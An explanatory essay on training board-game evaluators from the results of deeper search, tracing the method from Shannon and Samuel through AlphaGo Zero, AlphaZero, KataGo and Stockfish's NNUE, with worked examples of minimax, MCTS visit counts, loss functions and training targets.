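# Training game evaluators on the results of deeper search

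## Search, evaluators and the idea of learning from search

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves using a search and an evaluator. The search plays out possible continuations, and the evaluator gives a numerical score to each position where the search stops. The evaluator, which is a neural network in modern programs, does not look ahead. Since the 1950s programmers have used the search to improve the evaluator. The program searches ahead from a position, and a training procedure adjusts the evaluator so that its immediate score for that position comes closer to the result of the search. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, uses a version of this method, as do the open-source programs KataGo, for Go, and Stockfish, for chess.

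The method matters outside games because it may be a working example of amplification, which means calling a weak judge many times to get a better judgement than one call gives. Whether it counts as amplification is debatable. A more practical open question is whether this training removes the errors that an opponent can exploit or only moves them elsewhere.

### Why a program has to stop and score

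Shannon (1950) explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that because chess has no dice or hidden cards, every position is either a forced win for White, a draw with correct play or a forced win for Black. If a function f(P) gave +1, 0 or −1 for these cases respectively, a machine playing White could play perfectly by trying each legal move and choosing one that led to the position with the highest f. For Nim, a game of taking matches from piles, such a function needs only a little binary arithmetic, but nobody knows a simple one for chess.

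In principle, a machine could compute f by searching to the end of every possible game. Shannon estimated that a typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and a game of 40 moves gives 10^120 variations. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon also estimated that a dictionary with the right move for every position would need about 10^43 entries. Go has far more positions, about 10^170 legal ones according to *AlphaGo*, a set of university lecture notes.

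So a program looks a limited number of moves ahead and uses an estimate in place of f. Shannon's sample estimate counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, subtracts the opponent's total, and makes small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. He offered it as an illustration and acknowledged that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity". They fail badly in the middle of an exchange. When White captures Black's queen, the count puts White nine points ahead, although Black may be about to capture White's queen in return. Shannon proposed following the exchange to its end before counting.

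### Two ways of looking ahead

An invented example shows how far a searched value can differ from a direct score. White is a pawn down, so a plain piece count scores the position −1 from White's side. White has three moves to consider, and Black has two replies to each.

| White's move | Black's reply | Piece count afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an undefended knight | Takes a pawn | +1 |
| Takes an undefended knight | Makes a quiet move | +2 |
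| Takes a defended pawn with the queen | Takes the queen | −9 |
| Takes a defended pawn with the queen | Makes a quiet move | 0 |
| Makes a quiet move | Takes a pawn | −2 |
| Makes a quiet move | Moves the knight to safety | −1 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest number, so White's three moves are worth +1, −9 and −2. White will choose the highest of these, so the position's searched value is +1, compared with a direct score of −1. This rule of alternating maximum and minimum is called minimax.

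Alpha-beta search, the method Stockfish uses, finds the minimax answer with less work by skipping lines that cannot change it. Once the search has found that taking the knight secures +1, it turns to the queen's capture and finds the reply that wins the queen for Black. It can then skip the other reply, because Black can already hold White to −9 and White does better by taking the knight. The reduction in work grows quickly with depth. With 30 moves at every turn, a search four plies deep (a ply is one move by one player) has 810,000 final positions. If alpha-beta happens to try the best moves first, it needs to score only about 1,800 of them.

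Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which AlphaZero and KataGo use, grows its tree one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move, and the search favours moves with a high probability, a good average score so far, or few previous tries. The evaluator scores the new position, and that score enters the average of every position along the path. The standard measure of how much a program searched is the number of rounds, usually called visits. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero ran 800 visits per move during training.

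In the example above, suppose that 90 of 100 visits end at the +1 position, four at +2, three at −9 and three at −2. The average is 0.65. As visits pile up on the best line the average moves towards +1, though it gets there gradually and keeps some trace of the bad moves it tried. (AlphaZero's scores are expected game results between −1 and +1, where the table uses pawns, but the averaging is the same.)

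Silver and colleagues argue that the averaging in MCTS lets a network's errors cancel, while minimax carries the largest ones up to the position at the top of the tree. This helps explain why AlphaZero could play so well while examining 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. But errors do not always cancel. Suppose that in the example Black's pawn capture also opens a winning attack, which a piece count does not measure. Minimax then returns +1 for a lost position. Averaging over later positions corrects this only if the evaluator's scores reflect the attack in some of them. If none do, the errors cannot cancel because they are all in the same direction.

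### The searched value as a lesson

Still, the searched value is usually better than the direct score. Looking ahead resolves captures whose outcomes a direct score can only estimate, and near the end of a game it reaches positions whose scores are set by the rules. The searched value could therefore serve as a training target, the number that an evaluator learns to predict for a position. In the example, the training pair would be the original position and +1. After training on many such pairs, the evaluator should give credit for an undefended knight without any search, and a search of the same depth will then be based on better scores.

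In July 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM described a working checkers program that learned from its own look-ahead. It ran on an IBM 704, usually took about 30 seconds a move, and looked at least three plies ahead, going further while captures were pending. Samuel tried two ways of learning from the look-ahead.

The simpler method was memory. The program saved positions from its games with their searched scores, which helped only when the same position came up again. If a saved position appeared at the end of a later three-ply search, its score already included three plies of search, so the program was in effect using a six-ply score. It could then save that score and build on it in later searches. With some 53,000 positions on tape, the program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as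 many positions to improve there.

Samuel's other method changed the evaluator itself, which was a weighted sum of 16 features drawn from a list of 38, plus a fixed term for the advantage in pieces. After each move, the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score it got by searching from the current one, and Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low and that the features favoring the program deserved more weight. The program kept a running correlation between each feature's sign and the sign of delta, and set the weights from those correlations. Samuel described the aim as making the score of the present position match the score at the end of the line of play most likely to follow. A perfect evaluator of this kind would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game, and therefore to Shannon's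 f.

Much of the program's practice came from self-play, in which it produced training games by playing against itself. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept its weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's when Alpha did well enough. Over the first 28 games, the program went from playing extremely poorly to being what Samuel called "a better-than-average player". The learning was erratic, and features rose to the top of the list and then dropped away again. A revised version was steadier. Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six of its first 28 games against Beta, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the earlier version. Samuel warned that the two records were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from updating during some of the tests.

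In a footnote, Samuel admits that his argument contains a fallacy. An evaluator that counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly with its own look-ahead, because the number never changes, but it would be useless. Samuel's program ruled this out with a fixed piece-advantage term. Since an evaluator can agree with its own search and still be wrong, training has to tie its scores to the actual game. AlphaZero does this by training on the final results of its self-play games.

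The program soon played a good middle game and usually finished off an opponent once it was a piece ahead. But after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner, a pair of squares where a king can shuttle back and forth. This gap is unsurprising, since 28 games is very little training by later standards, but it is an early example of how a program can become much stronger overall and keep a specific weakness that an informed opponent could aim for.

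In 1988, Richard Sutton called Samuel's checkers program the earliest and best-known use of temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that correct an earlier prediction using a later one. Silver and colleagues describe two later chess programs that applied these methods to alpha-beta search. KnightCap reached human master level. Meep, which learned from every position in its search tree, started from random weights, trained by self-play, and won 13 of 15 games against international masters.

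### The loop: amplify, then distil

Neural networks made learning from search far more powerful. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a Go program that started with an untrained network. The program played games against itself, using the network and a search together. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves and winners of those games, and the program used the improved network in its search for the next round. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

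Each round has two steps. In the first, amplification, the program calls its network hundreds of times on positions in a search tree and reaches a better judgement than a single call would give. The second, distillation, trains a fast network to reproduce the answers of a slower or stronger process, here the search. A single call to the network then gives a judgement closer to the search's, and the next search uses the improved network.

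Programs differ in what they learn from search. AlphaZero's network learns its move probabilities from the search but its position scores from the results of games played using that search. In August 2020, Stockfish's developers took an approach closer to Samuel's by adding NNUE, a small network trained on evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth.

On 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind's announcement, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano compared AlphaGo Zero's loop to a method he had proposed for training trustworthy AI. His method would call a weak but aligned system many times to work through a hard question, then train the system to give the resulting answer directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed the proposal for tasks too complicated for a person to judge, building the training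 signal for a hard problem from solutions to easier subproblems.

### Measuring strength, and what happens to an error

Researchers in this field usually report results as Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. With a lead of d points it is $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, where a win is worth 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, and 200 points about 76%. AlphaZero's 60 wins in 100 Go games against an earlier program correspond to a lead of about 70 points.

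An Elo rating sums up a program's results against a particular pool of opponents. If none of them knows how to reach a certain kind of position, the program's mistakes there don't lower its rating, so a highly rated program can still have a serious weakness. Most of an evaluator's mistakes are harmless, because the search corrects them or the positions never come up in the game. An error is exploitable if an opponent can steer the game into the misjudged position and win from it.

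A checkers program might overrate positions with its pieces along one edge of the board, and an opponent might find a way to lure the pieces there and trap them. After the programmers retrain the evaluator on games of this kind, the error is *closed* if no opponent can profit from it any more, however much effort they put in. It is *narrowed* if the trap still exists but takes more computing time, practice games or human expertise to find. It is *relocated* if the program now defends that edge properly, but a similar trap works elsewhere on the board and takes about as much effort to find as the old one did.

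It is much harder to show that retraining has closed an error than to show that it has narrowed or relocated it. When the old trap stops working, any of the three may have happened, and only new attempts to beat the retrained program can distinguish them. Finding a new trap shows that the error was not closed, but failing to find one shows only that any remaining trap takes more effort to find than the attacker put in.

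## How AlphaZero's networks learn from search

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero each use a single neural network. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), write it as $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where s is a position and θ is the network's adjustable weights. The output p is a list of probabilities, one for each legal move, and v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. We will keep calling the two outputs the policy network and the value network, even though they share most of their weights, because training gives them different targets.

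In each cycle of self-play and training, the program saves every position with the search's move probabilities and the game's eventual winner, and adjusts the network's parameters θ to fit these records.

### Choosing which move to explore

MCTS keeps four numbers for each move a from each position s in its tree. P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave the move before any search, known as its prior. N(s, a) counts the move's visits, W(s, a) adds up the values found below it, and Q(s, a) is their average, W/N, or zero before the first visit. At each position on its way down the tree, a visit follows the move with the highest score on this formula, a version of a rule called PUCT:

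$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The sum runs over all legal moves b from s. The first term favours moves with a high average value so far. The second is a bonus, scaled by the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, for moves that have a high prior probability from the network and few visits. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it through the square root. As the search proceeds, the choice of move therefore depends less on the prior and more on the average value.

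When the search reaches a new position, it calls the network once to get a prior probability for each move and a value for the position. It includes this value in the average for each move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. If the game is over, the search uses the actual result instead of the network's value.

### One position in numbers

Suppose that a position has three legal moves and the network gives them priors of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $c_{\text{puct}}$ be 1 and let the average value below each move stay the same throughout. (In a real search the averages shift as the tree grows.) Applying the formula 800 times gives these visits:

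| Move | Prior | Average value | Visits after 100 | Visits after 800 | Share of 800 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.10 | 24 | 80 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.30 | 75 | 715 | 0.894 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.20 | 1 | 5 | 0.006 |

After 100 visits, move A scores 0.10 + 0.60 × 10/25 = 0.340, move B scores 0.30 + 0.30 × 10/76 = 0.339, and move C scores 0.300. The search visits A next, although B has the better average, because A has received a smaller share of the visits than its prior. By 800 visits, the bonuses are small and B has received nearly nine tenths of the visits.

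The search then turns its visit counts into probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature, τ, controls how much the program varies its play. At τ = 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, so the program in the example would play B about 89% of the time. When τ is close to zero, the program almost always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, so that the games would differ, and a τ close to zero after that.

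The list π = (0.100, 0.894, 0.006) is also the new target for the policy network. B's average of +0.30 affects this target only by increasing the number of visits to B, so the network learns how much of a search to devote to each move, rather than how good each move is.

Suppose also that the network's direct score for the position was v = +0.15. The search's average value over all 800 visits is somewhat higher, at +0.28. The player to move eventually loses the game, so the program stores the position with π and z = −1, the result from that player's point of view.

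### The loss that joins the two targets

Training adjusts θ to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the stored targets:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between the result and the network's prediction. In the example, it is (−1 − 0.15)², or 1.32. If the player had won, it would have been 0.72.

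The second term compares the network's probabilities with the search's. The notation $\pi^{\top}\log p$ means multiplying each move's π by the logarithm of its p and adding up the products. With the original priors this term is 1.14. It falls to its minimum of 0.36 if the network learns to output exactly π. The minimum is above zero because π is spread over several moves. The third term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, multiplied by a small constant c, which is 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. It discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising its training games.

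A training step computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For this position, the step would raise the probability of B, lower the probabilities of A and C, and lower v. Each step averages over thousands of positions (2,048 in AlphaGo Zero and 4,096 in AlphaZero), so a single lost game has little effect.

### Copying the search and predicting the result

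The policy network copies the search directly. If the search changes its mind about a position, the policy target changes with it.

The value network, by contrast, learns from the results of games. In the example, its target is −1 because the player to move lost, and the search's estimate of the position, +0.28, is not used in the loss. If the same position came up in 1,000 games and the player to move won 640 and lost the other 360, the average of z would be +0.28, and that is the v with the lowest average squared error. The value network therefore learns the average result of games the program plays against itself, with search choosing the moves for both sides. A better search improves the value network only by changing how those games go.

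A programmer could instead train v to predict the search's +0.28. Silver and colleagues note that Guo and others had done this for Atari video games, although their search never made use of the network it had trained. The searched value has practical advantages. It is available as soon as the search ends, and it does not jump between −1 and +1 according to a mistake made 50 moves later. But most of it comes from the network's own scores for later positions. Unless the search reaches the end of the game, the network would be learning from its own opinions, the circularity that Samuel's square-counting evaluator illustrates. The game result avoids it because it comes from the rules. (Experiments comparing the two kinds of target come later.)

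A result of z = +1 means that a player won this particular game, while Shannon's f would give the result under perfect play. Suppose that White habitually enters a position where Black has a winning reply, but neither copy of the program finds it, so White keeps winning. Each game is scored correctly under the rules, but the value network wrongly learns that the position is good for White.

The selection formula shows how a search can overlook a reply for so long. If the reply has a prior of 0.001 and no visits, its score after 800 visits to other moves is only 0.001 × 28.3, or about 0.03. The search would never try it in a position like the example, where B scores about 0.31. AlphaGo Zero makes such oversights less likely by mixing random noise into the priors of the moves available in the current position. A quarter of each prior comes from the noise, and in Go most of the noise falls on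 a few moves. If the overlooked reply gets a 0.2 share of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.05 and the search tries it within the first 100 visits. But the program adds noise only to moves it could play now, so Black's reply keeps its old prior while White is still considering whether to enter the position.

Resignation can also make a training result wrong. To save computing time, AlphaGo Zero resigned games when its search values fell below a threshold, so the recorded winner of those games depended on the search's evaluation of an unfinished position. To check those evaluations, Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10% of games, and they set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games the program could have won.

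### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games against itself, and training used positions from the latest 500,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps produced a candidate network, which replaced the best network only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game match against it. This kept a bad batch of training from lowering the quality of the next games.

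AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest weights. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes this change and several others. Chess and shogi games can end in draws, so z can also be 0, and v estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero had made eight training examples from every Go position by rotating and reflecting the board. AlphaZero stopped doing this because chess and shogi do not have the same symmetries.

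| | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per move in training | 1,600 | 800 |
| Possible results z | −1, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Network used for self-play | Best so far | Latest |
| Rotated and reflected positions | Yes | No |
| Positions per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Training steps | 700,000 (first run) | 700,000 per game |

None of these changes seems to have done much harm. In the 2018 paper, AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, even though it did not use the board's symmetries. The comparison does not isolate the effect of any one change, because AlphaZero also trained on larger batches and many more games. According to Silver and colleagues' 2017 preprint, it played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go.

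AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. Human players learn very early about ladders, sequences of forced moves that can chase a group of stones across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero was slow to understand them. The loss gives no priority to basic skills, so ladders affect training only as far as they change the visit counts and results in the program's own games.

### The original AlphaGo searched only when it played

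The first version of AlphaGo also combined a policy network, a value network and MCTS, but it did not use search to train the networks. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages of training.

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, first used a policy network trained on 30 million positions from games between people on an internet Go server. The network predicted the human move 57% of the time in games not used in training. A copy of it then played against its own earlier versions, choosing moves from its probabilities with no look-ahead. Training made every move the copy had played more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This method, called policy gradient, produced a network that beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

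Policy gradient penalizes a good move in a lost game as much as the blunder that lost it, so good moves come out ahead only over many games. AlphaZero's policy target is more specific because it comes from a search at each move. In the worked example, training made B more likely even though the player lost, because the search favored B. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, contrasts this with simple policy-gradient training of language models, which has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) led to a right answer. It also calls the search's suggestion "strictly better" at every move. Silver and colleagues claimed only that the search's probabilities usually select much stronger moves, and the theoretical guarantee is weaker still, as a later section explains.

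In the third stage, AlphaGo's value network learned to predict the winner of games that the improved policy network played against itself. The first attempt to train a value network used complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share one result, so the network memorised results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

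The trained value network used 15,000 times less computing than having the policy network play a position out many times and averaging the results, and it nearly matched that method. This was already a form of distillation, but it distilled repeated play without look-ahead. If White could win a position only through a combination that the policy network would not find unaided, White would usually lose the games, and the value network would learn to predict a loss.

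AlphaGo used search only in actual matches. The search worked better with the human-trained policy network than with the stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network had settled on a single best one. A training target made from visit counts partly avoids this problem because it leaves some probability on every move the search visited repeatedly.

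The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had a value network that learned from the results of fast games AlphaGo itself had played. The developers repeated the procedure several times. In their paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues call this approach an initial step towards the later algorithm.

### What KataGo changes

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run required the equivalent of about 41 years of computing on one of Google's specialised chips. Wu's program, KataGo, follows the same cycle, starting from random play. In 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, with about a fiftieth of the computing.

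Much of the saving comes from getting more information out of each game. A result is one bit, and every position in the game shares it. KataGo's network therefore also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end, and the final difference in score. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership error is large in that corner and small elsewhere. Like z, these targets come from applying the rules to the finished board. The network also predicts the search's move probabilities for the opponent's next turn, a target with about a seventh of the weight of the main policy target. KataGo never uses this prediction in play, but learning it improves the network.

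Another change is to vary the length of the search. The value network benefits from many games, even fairly quick ones, but the policy network needs long searches, because a short one mostly returns the prior. In the worked example, two of the first three visits would go to A and one to B. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a fast one on the rest, and saves only the fully searched positions for training. At the start of Wu's main run, the full search had 600 visits and the fast one 100, an average of 225 a turn. The same total number of visits yields about 2.7 times as many games as 600 visits on every turn would, but only two thirds as many policy targets. After two days, Wu raised the limits to 1,000 and 200.

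KataGo also explores differently, because Wu noticed that when noise led the search to a good new move, the network's first evaluation of it was often poor and the search dropped it at once. KataGo therefore guarantees every move it has tried a minimum of $\sqrt{2P(a)\sum_b N(b)}$ visits, where P already includes the noise. A move with a prior of 0.05 gets at least 10 of the first 1,000 visits. Most such moves are bad, and AlphaZero would have included the extra visits in the policy target. KataGo subtracts them before training unless the search found the move to be worth its visits, so the policy target no longer exactly matches the search's visit counts.

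Wu measured how much each technique contributed by repeating about two days of training without it. The complete version reached an Elo rating of 1,329 on a scale specific to this experiment. The slowdown in the table is the amount of self-play computing the reduced version needed to reach its rating, divided by the amount the complete version needed to reach that same rating.

| Removed from KataGo | Elo | Slowdown |
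|---|---|---|
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Mixture of full and fast searches | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Guaranteed visits and their later removal | 1,276 | 1.25 |

The six factors multiply to about nine, well short of fifty. Wu cautions that they are approximate and would probably differ in a full-length run. The table also omits other savings, such as starting with a small network and moving to larger ones. The Go-specific inputs include a marker for stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, so KataGo is given from the start some of what AlphaGo Zero learned late in training.

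### Choosing where games start

A program that always starts from an empty board learns only about positions its own play leads to. To vary its games, KataGo plays on boards from 9×9 to 19×19, changes the points White receives for moving second, and sometimes gives Black free moves at the start. In 5% of games, soon after the opening, it randomly selects three to ten candidate moves, plays the one the network scores highest, and continues from there.

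At 2.5% of positions, KataGo also branches off to try an alternative move, which it draws at random from the policy network's probabilities or, occasionally, from all legal moves. It runs a full search on the new position and usually stops there. Such a branch has no game result, so for this small part of its training the value network learns to predict the search's estimated winning chance instead. Wu did this to teach the network how to answer moves that a full search would not normally play.

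Developers can choose the starting positions for training games. In the run described in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, some games began from positions in problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyoron, a classical collection of very hard Go problems. The developers gave KataGo the positions without any human opinion on the best move or the likely result. They set White's compensation points so that KataGo rated each position as even, so an error of a point or two could decide the game.

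In October 2023 the KataGo project released a network for the 9×9 board after several months of extra training on chosen positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged. It was probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, but *Extra Networks* warns that it will have forgotten how to judge other board sizes. The loss covers only positions in the training data, so a network can get worse at positions that are no longer included. Later attempts to fix KataGo's weakness against cyclic groups also used chosen starting positions.

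### KataGo's training in 2026

KataGo's main public training run is still under way, using games that contributors generate by running the program. KataGo's training site announces the new networks and software that the run adopts. Its developers have also added methods that the 2019 paper does not cover, so the paper's settings describe the basic method but not every detail of current training.

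In April 2026, KataGo's current run began using a network for self-play from two outside contributors, hzyhhzy and ZhiziGo, who also supplied the additional data they had trained it on. In July, KataGo released its first version to support transformers, a different type of network, and planned to move self-play to them as well. A gain in strength during 2026 may therefore come from a new network design or outside data as well as from further rounds of search and training.

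## How Stockfish's network learns from search

Stockfish's alpha-beta search examines far more positions than MCTS, over 500 million a second on the most powerful hardware, according to Stockfish's notes on version 18. Stockfish therefore needs an evaluator that takes much less computation per position than the networks of AlphaZero and KataGo. Its evaluator, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), produces only a score for each position. Stockfish has no policy network and orders moves by other rules.

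Yu Nasu introduced NNUE in 2018 for shogi. *Stockfish NNUE*, an article from the Chess Programming Wiki, describes how it came to chess. The shogi program YaneuraOu already combined Nasu's network with a search taken from Stockfish, and its author, Motohiro Isozaki, predicted that NNUE would make Stockfish itself stronger. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, known as Nodchip, built NNUE into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept. The Stockfish project adopted NNUE in August 2020 and removed its handwritten evaluation three years later.

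### Updating the first layer

A simple version of the network has 768 inputs, one for each combination of 64 squares, six kinds of piece and two colours. An input is 1 if that piece is on that square and 0 otherwise. *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* (Lombardo, 2024) describes a larger version with a separate copy of these inputs for each square the player's king might occupy. That makes 49,152 inputs, of which at most 32 are 1 in any position.

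Each input has its own list of weights, and the first layer adds up the lists of all the inputs that are 1. Before version 18, Stockfish's source code set the length of each list at 3,072 numbers, so a full board required about 98,000 additions. But the search usually moves between positions that differ by a single move. When a white knight goes from g1 to f3, only two inputs change, and the program can correct the old total:

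$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{knight, g1}} + W_{\text{knight, f3}}$$

Here a is the accumulator, a running total made up of 3,072 numbers, and each W is one input's list of weights. The correction takes 6,144 operations, a sixteenth of the work. A capture changes three inputs. The program keeps one total for each player's point of view. A king move takes more work because every input on that side refers to the king's square, so the program has to rebuild that side's total. The next two layers have only 15 and 32 outputs, and the program recomputes them each time.

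The network also works in small whole numbers, because an ordinary processor can handle up to 64 of them at once. Rounding the weights introduces small errors. In Lombardo's network, almost all of these errors changed the predicted game result by less than 0.03, on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). Stockfish 19 uses quantization-aware training, which imitates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it.

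A larger network can judge positions better, but it is slower, so the program searches fewer of them. Linmiao Xu, a Stockfish contributor, enlarged the first layer from 2,048 to 2,560 numbers in September 2023. Xu's notes appear in *Dev Builds » 20230922-1726* (2023) on Next Chess Move, a site that tests each development version of Stockfish. The change slowed the program by about 12%. The new network failed a test in very fast games and another in slow games on one processor thread, but passed two tests with eight threads.

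The same trade-off affects the choice of inputs. In November 2025 Stockfish added threat inputs, each representing a pair of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second (sscg13, 2025, *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*). These inputs directly encode, for example, that White attacks a knight, which the network previously had to compute from where the pieces stood. But one move can create or remove several attacks, and each change requires another correction to the accumulator. In February 2026 the project dropped attacks on kings, which saved about 0.8 corrections per update (sscg13, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*). Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, removed more redundant threats, added inputs for pairs of pawns, and retired a second, smaller network.

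### From a search score to a training target

Each training example contains a position, a search score s and the result z of the game. In this section z is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss by the player to move. Search scores are in pawns or similar units, so the training program first has to convert them into expected results. Linscott, in *Pytorch NNUE training*, a forum thread from November 2020, gives the constants for a logistic curve. With s in pawns, it works out as:

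$$E(s)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-s/4}}$$

A level position has an expected result of 0.5, a one-pawn advantage 0.64 and a four-pawn advantage 0.91. A one-pawn advantage has the same expected result as a lead of 100 Elo points. The curve flattens at both ends. Going from one pawn ahead to two adds 0.12 to the expected result, while going from nine to ten adds only about 0.002, so training does little to make the scores of decided positions precise.

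The training target t mixes the converted score with the game result:

$$t=\lambda E(s)+(1-\lambda)z$$

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the target t depends on search scores and how much on game results. At λ = 1 the network learns only from search scores, much as Samuel's evaluator did, and at λ = 0 it learns only from game results, like AlphaZero's value network. Training converts the network's own score with the same kind of curve and adjusts the network's weights to bring the converted score closer to t.

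Suppose that White is a pawn down and the network's direct score is −1, which converts to 0.36. A search finds a quiet move that traps a black knight and returns a score of +1, or 0.64. The target then depends on λ and on how the game ended:

| λ | White lost | Draw | White won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.640 |
| 0.7 | 0.448 | 0.598 | 0.748 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |

Even if White lost, training with a λ of 0.7 raises the network's score, from −1 to about −0.4 pawns if training fits the target exactly. Training on the game result alone would lower the score.

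The mixture also limits how far results can correct a mistaken search. Suppose the trapped knight is bait for an attack that the search misses, and White scores an average of only 0.2 from such positions. The average target at λ = 0.7 is then 0.508, so training removes White's false advantage but teaches the network to rate the position as level. The results alone would put White about 2.4 pawns behind.

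The trainer's conversion now uses one logistic curve for the chance of winning and another for the chance of losing, which allows for draws. Any such curve depends on who is playing, because stronger players win more often from the same advantage. Stockfish has a separate model for displaying winning chances, and Nurnberg (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, refitted it to two million recent games. The model's main constant fell from 385 to 304, so a given internal score now means a higher chance of winning.

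A network can fit its targets better than another and still play worse. Linscott used an earlier, flatter curve to measure the loss of Stockfish's best network. The loss was worse than that of the networks from the new trainer, even though those networks were still about 80 Elo points weaker in play. Stockfish's developers therefore choose between networks by having them play games.

### Learning from Stockfish's own searches

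The network that Stockfish adopted in August 2020 learned from Stockfish's own evaluations at moderate depth. According to the copy of the Stockfish wiki in *SF wiki exploration*, the data generator plays games against itself and records positions with their evaluations. Nodchip's tools could also generate new data with a network they had just trained, so the cycle of search and training could be repeated.

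It was unclear how deep the search should be. Linscott and other developers trained a network on about two billion positions scored by a depth-5 search. They expected better scores to help, so they trained another from scratch on about a billion positions scored at depth 20, but it was far weaker. Linscott suspected that the network could not learn what such a deep search had found. The experiment does not prove this, because the deeper set was also smaller. Linscott had also just reported an error in the recorded game results, which would affect any run that used them.

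Another test from the same weeks used scores from depth 0, with essentially no look-ahead. The developer vondele started from Stockfish's best network, trained it further on these scores at λ = 1, and got a network of equal strength. This showed that the training code worked. The result also fits Samuel's footnote, in that a network can keep matching scores of its own quality without getting any better.

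Later data came from searches of a fixed number of positions rather than a fixed depth. The first stage of Stockfish 16.1's main network was trained on one such set, which contained 48.4 billion examples and was made by running Stockfish at 5,000 positions per move. Lombardo used the same set after first trying a few hundred million positions from games on the chess site Lichess, with scores from Stockfish. The networks trained on those positions had performed poorly.

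### Learning from Leela's games

Most of the scores soon came from another program, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that applies AlphaZero's method to chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes how this began as an April Fools' joke by one of the project's developers. A major computer tournament required each engine to generate its training data with its own search or evaluation. The developer put a version of Stockfish inside Leela, so that a network trained on Leela's games could arguably meet the rule. The joke needed a tool to convert Leela's data into the NNUE training format, and the project kept the tool.

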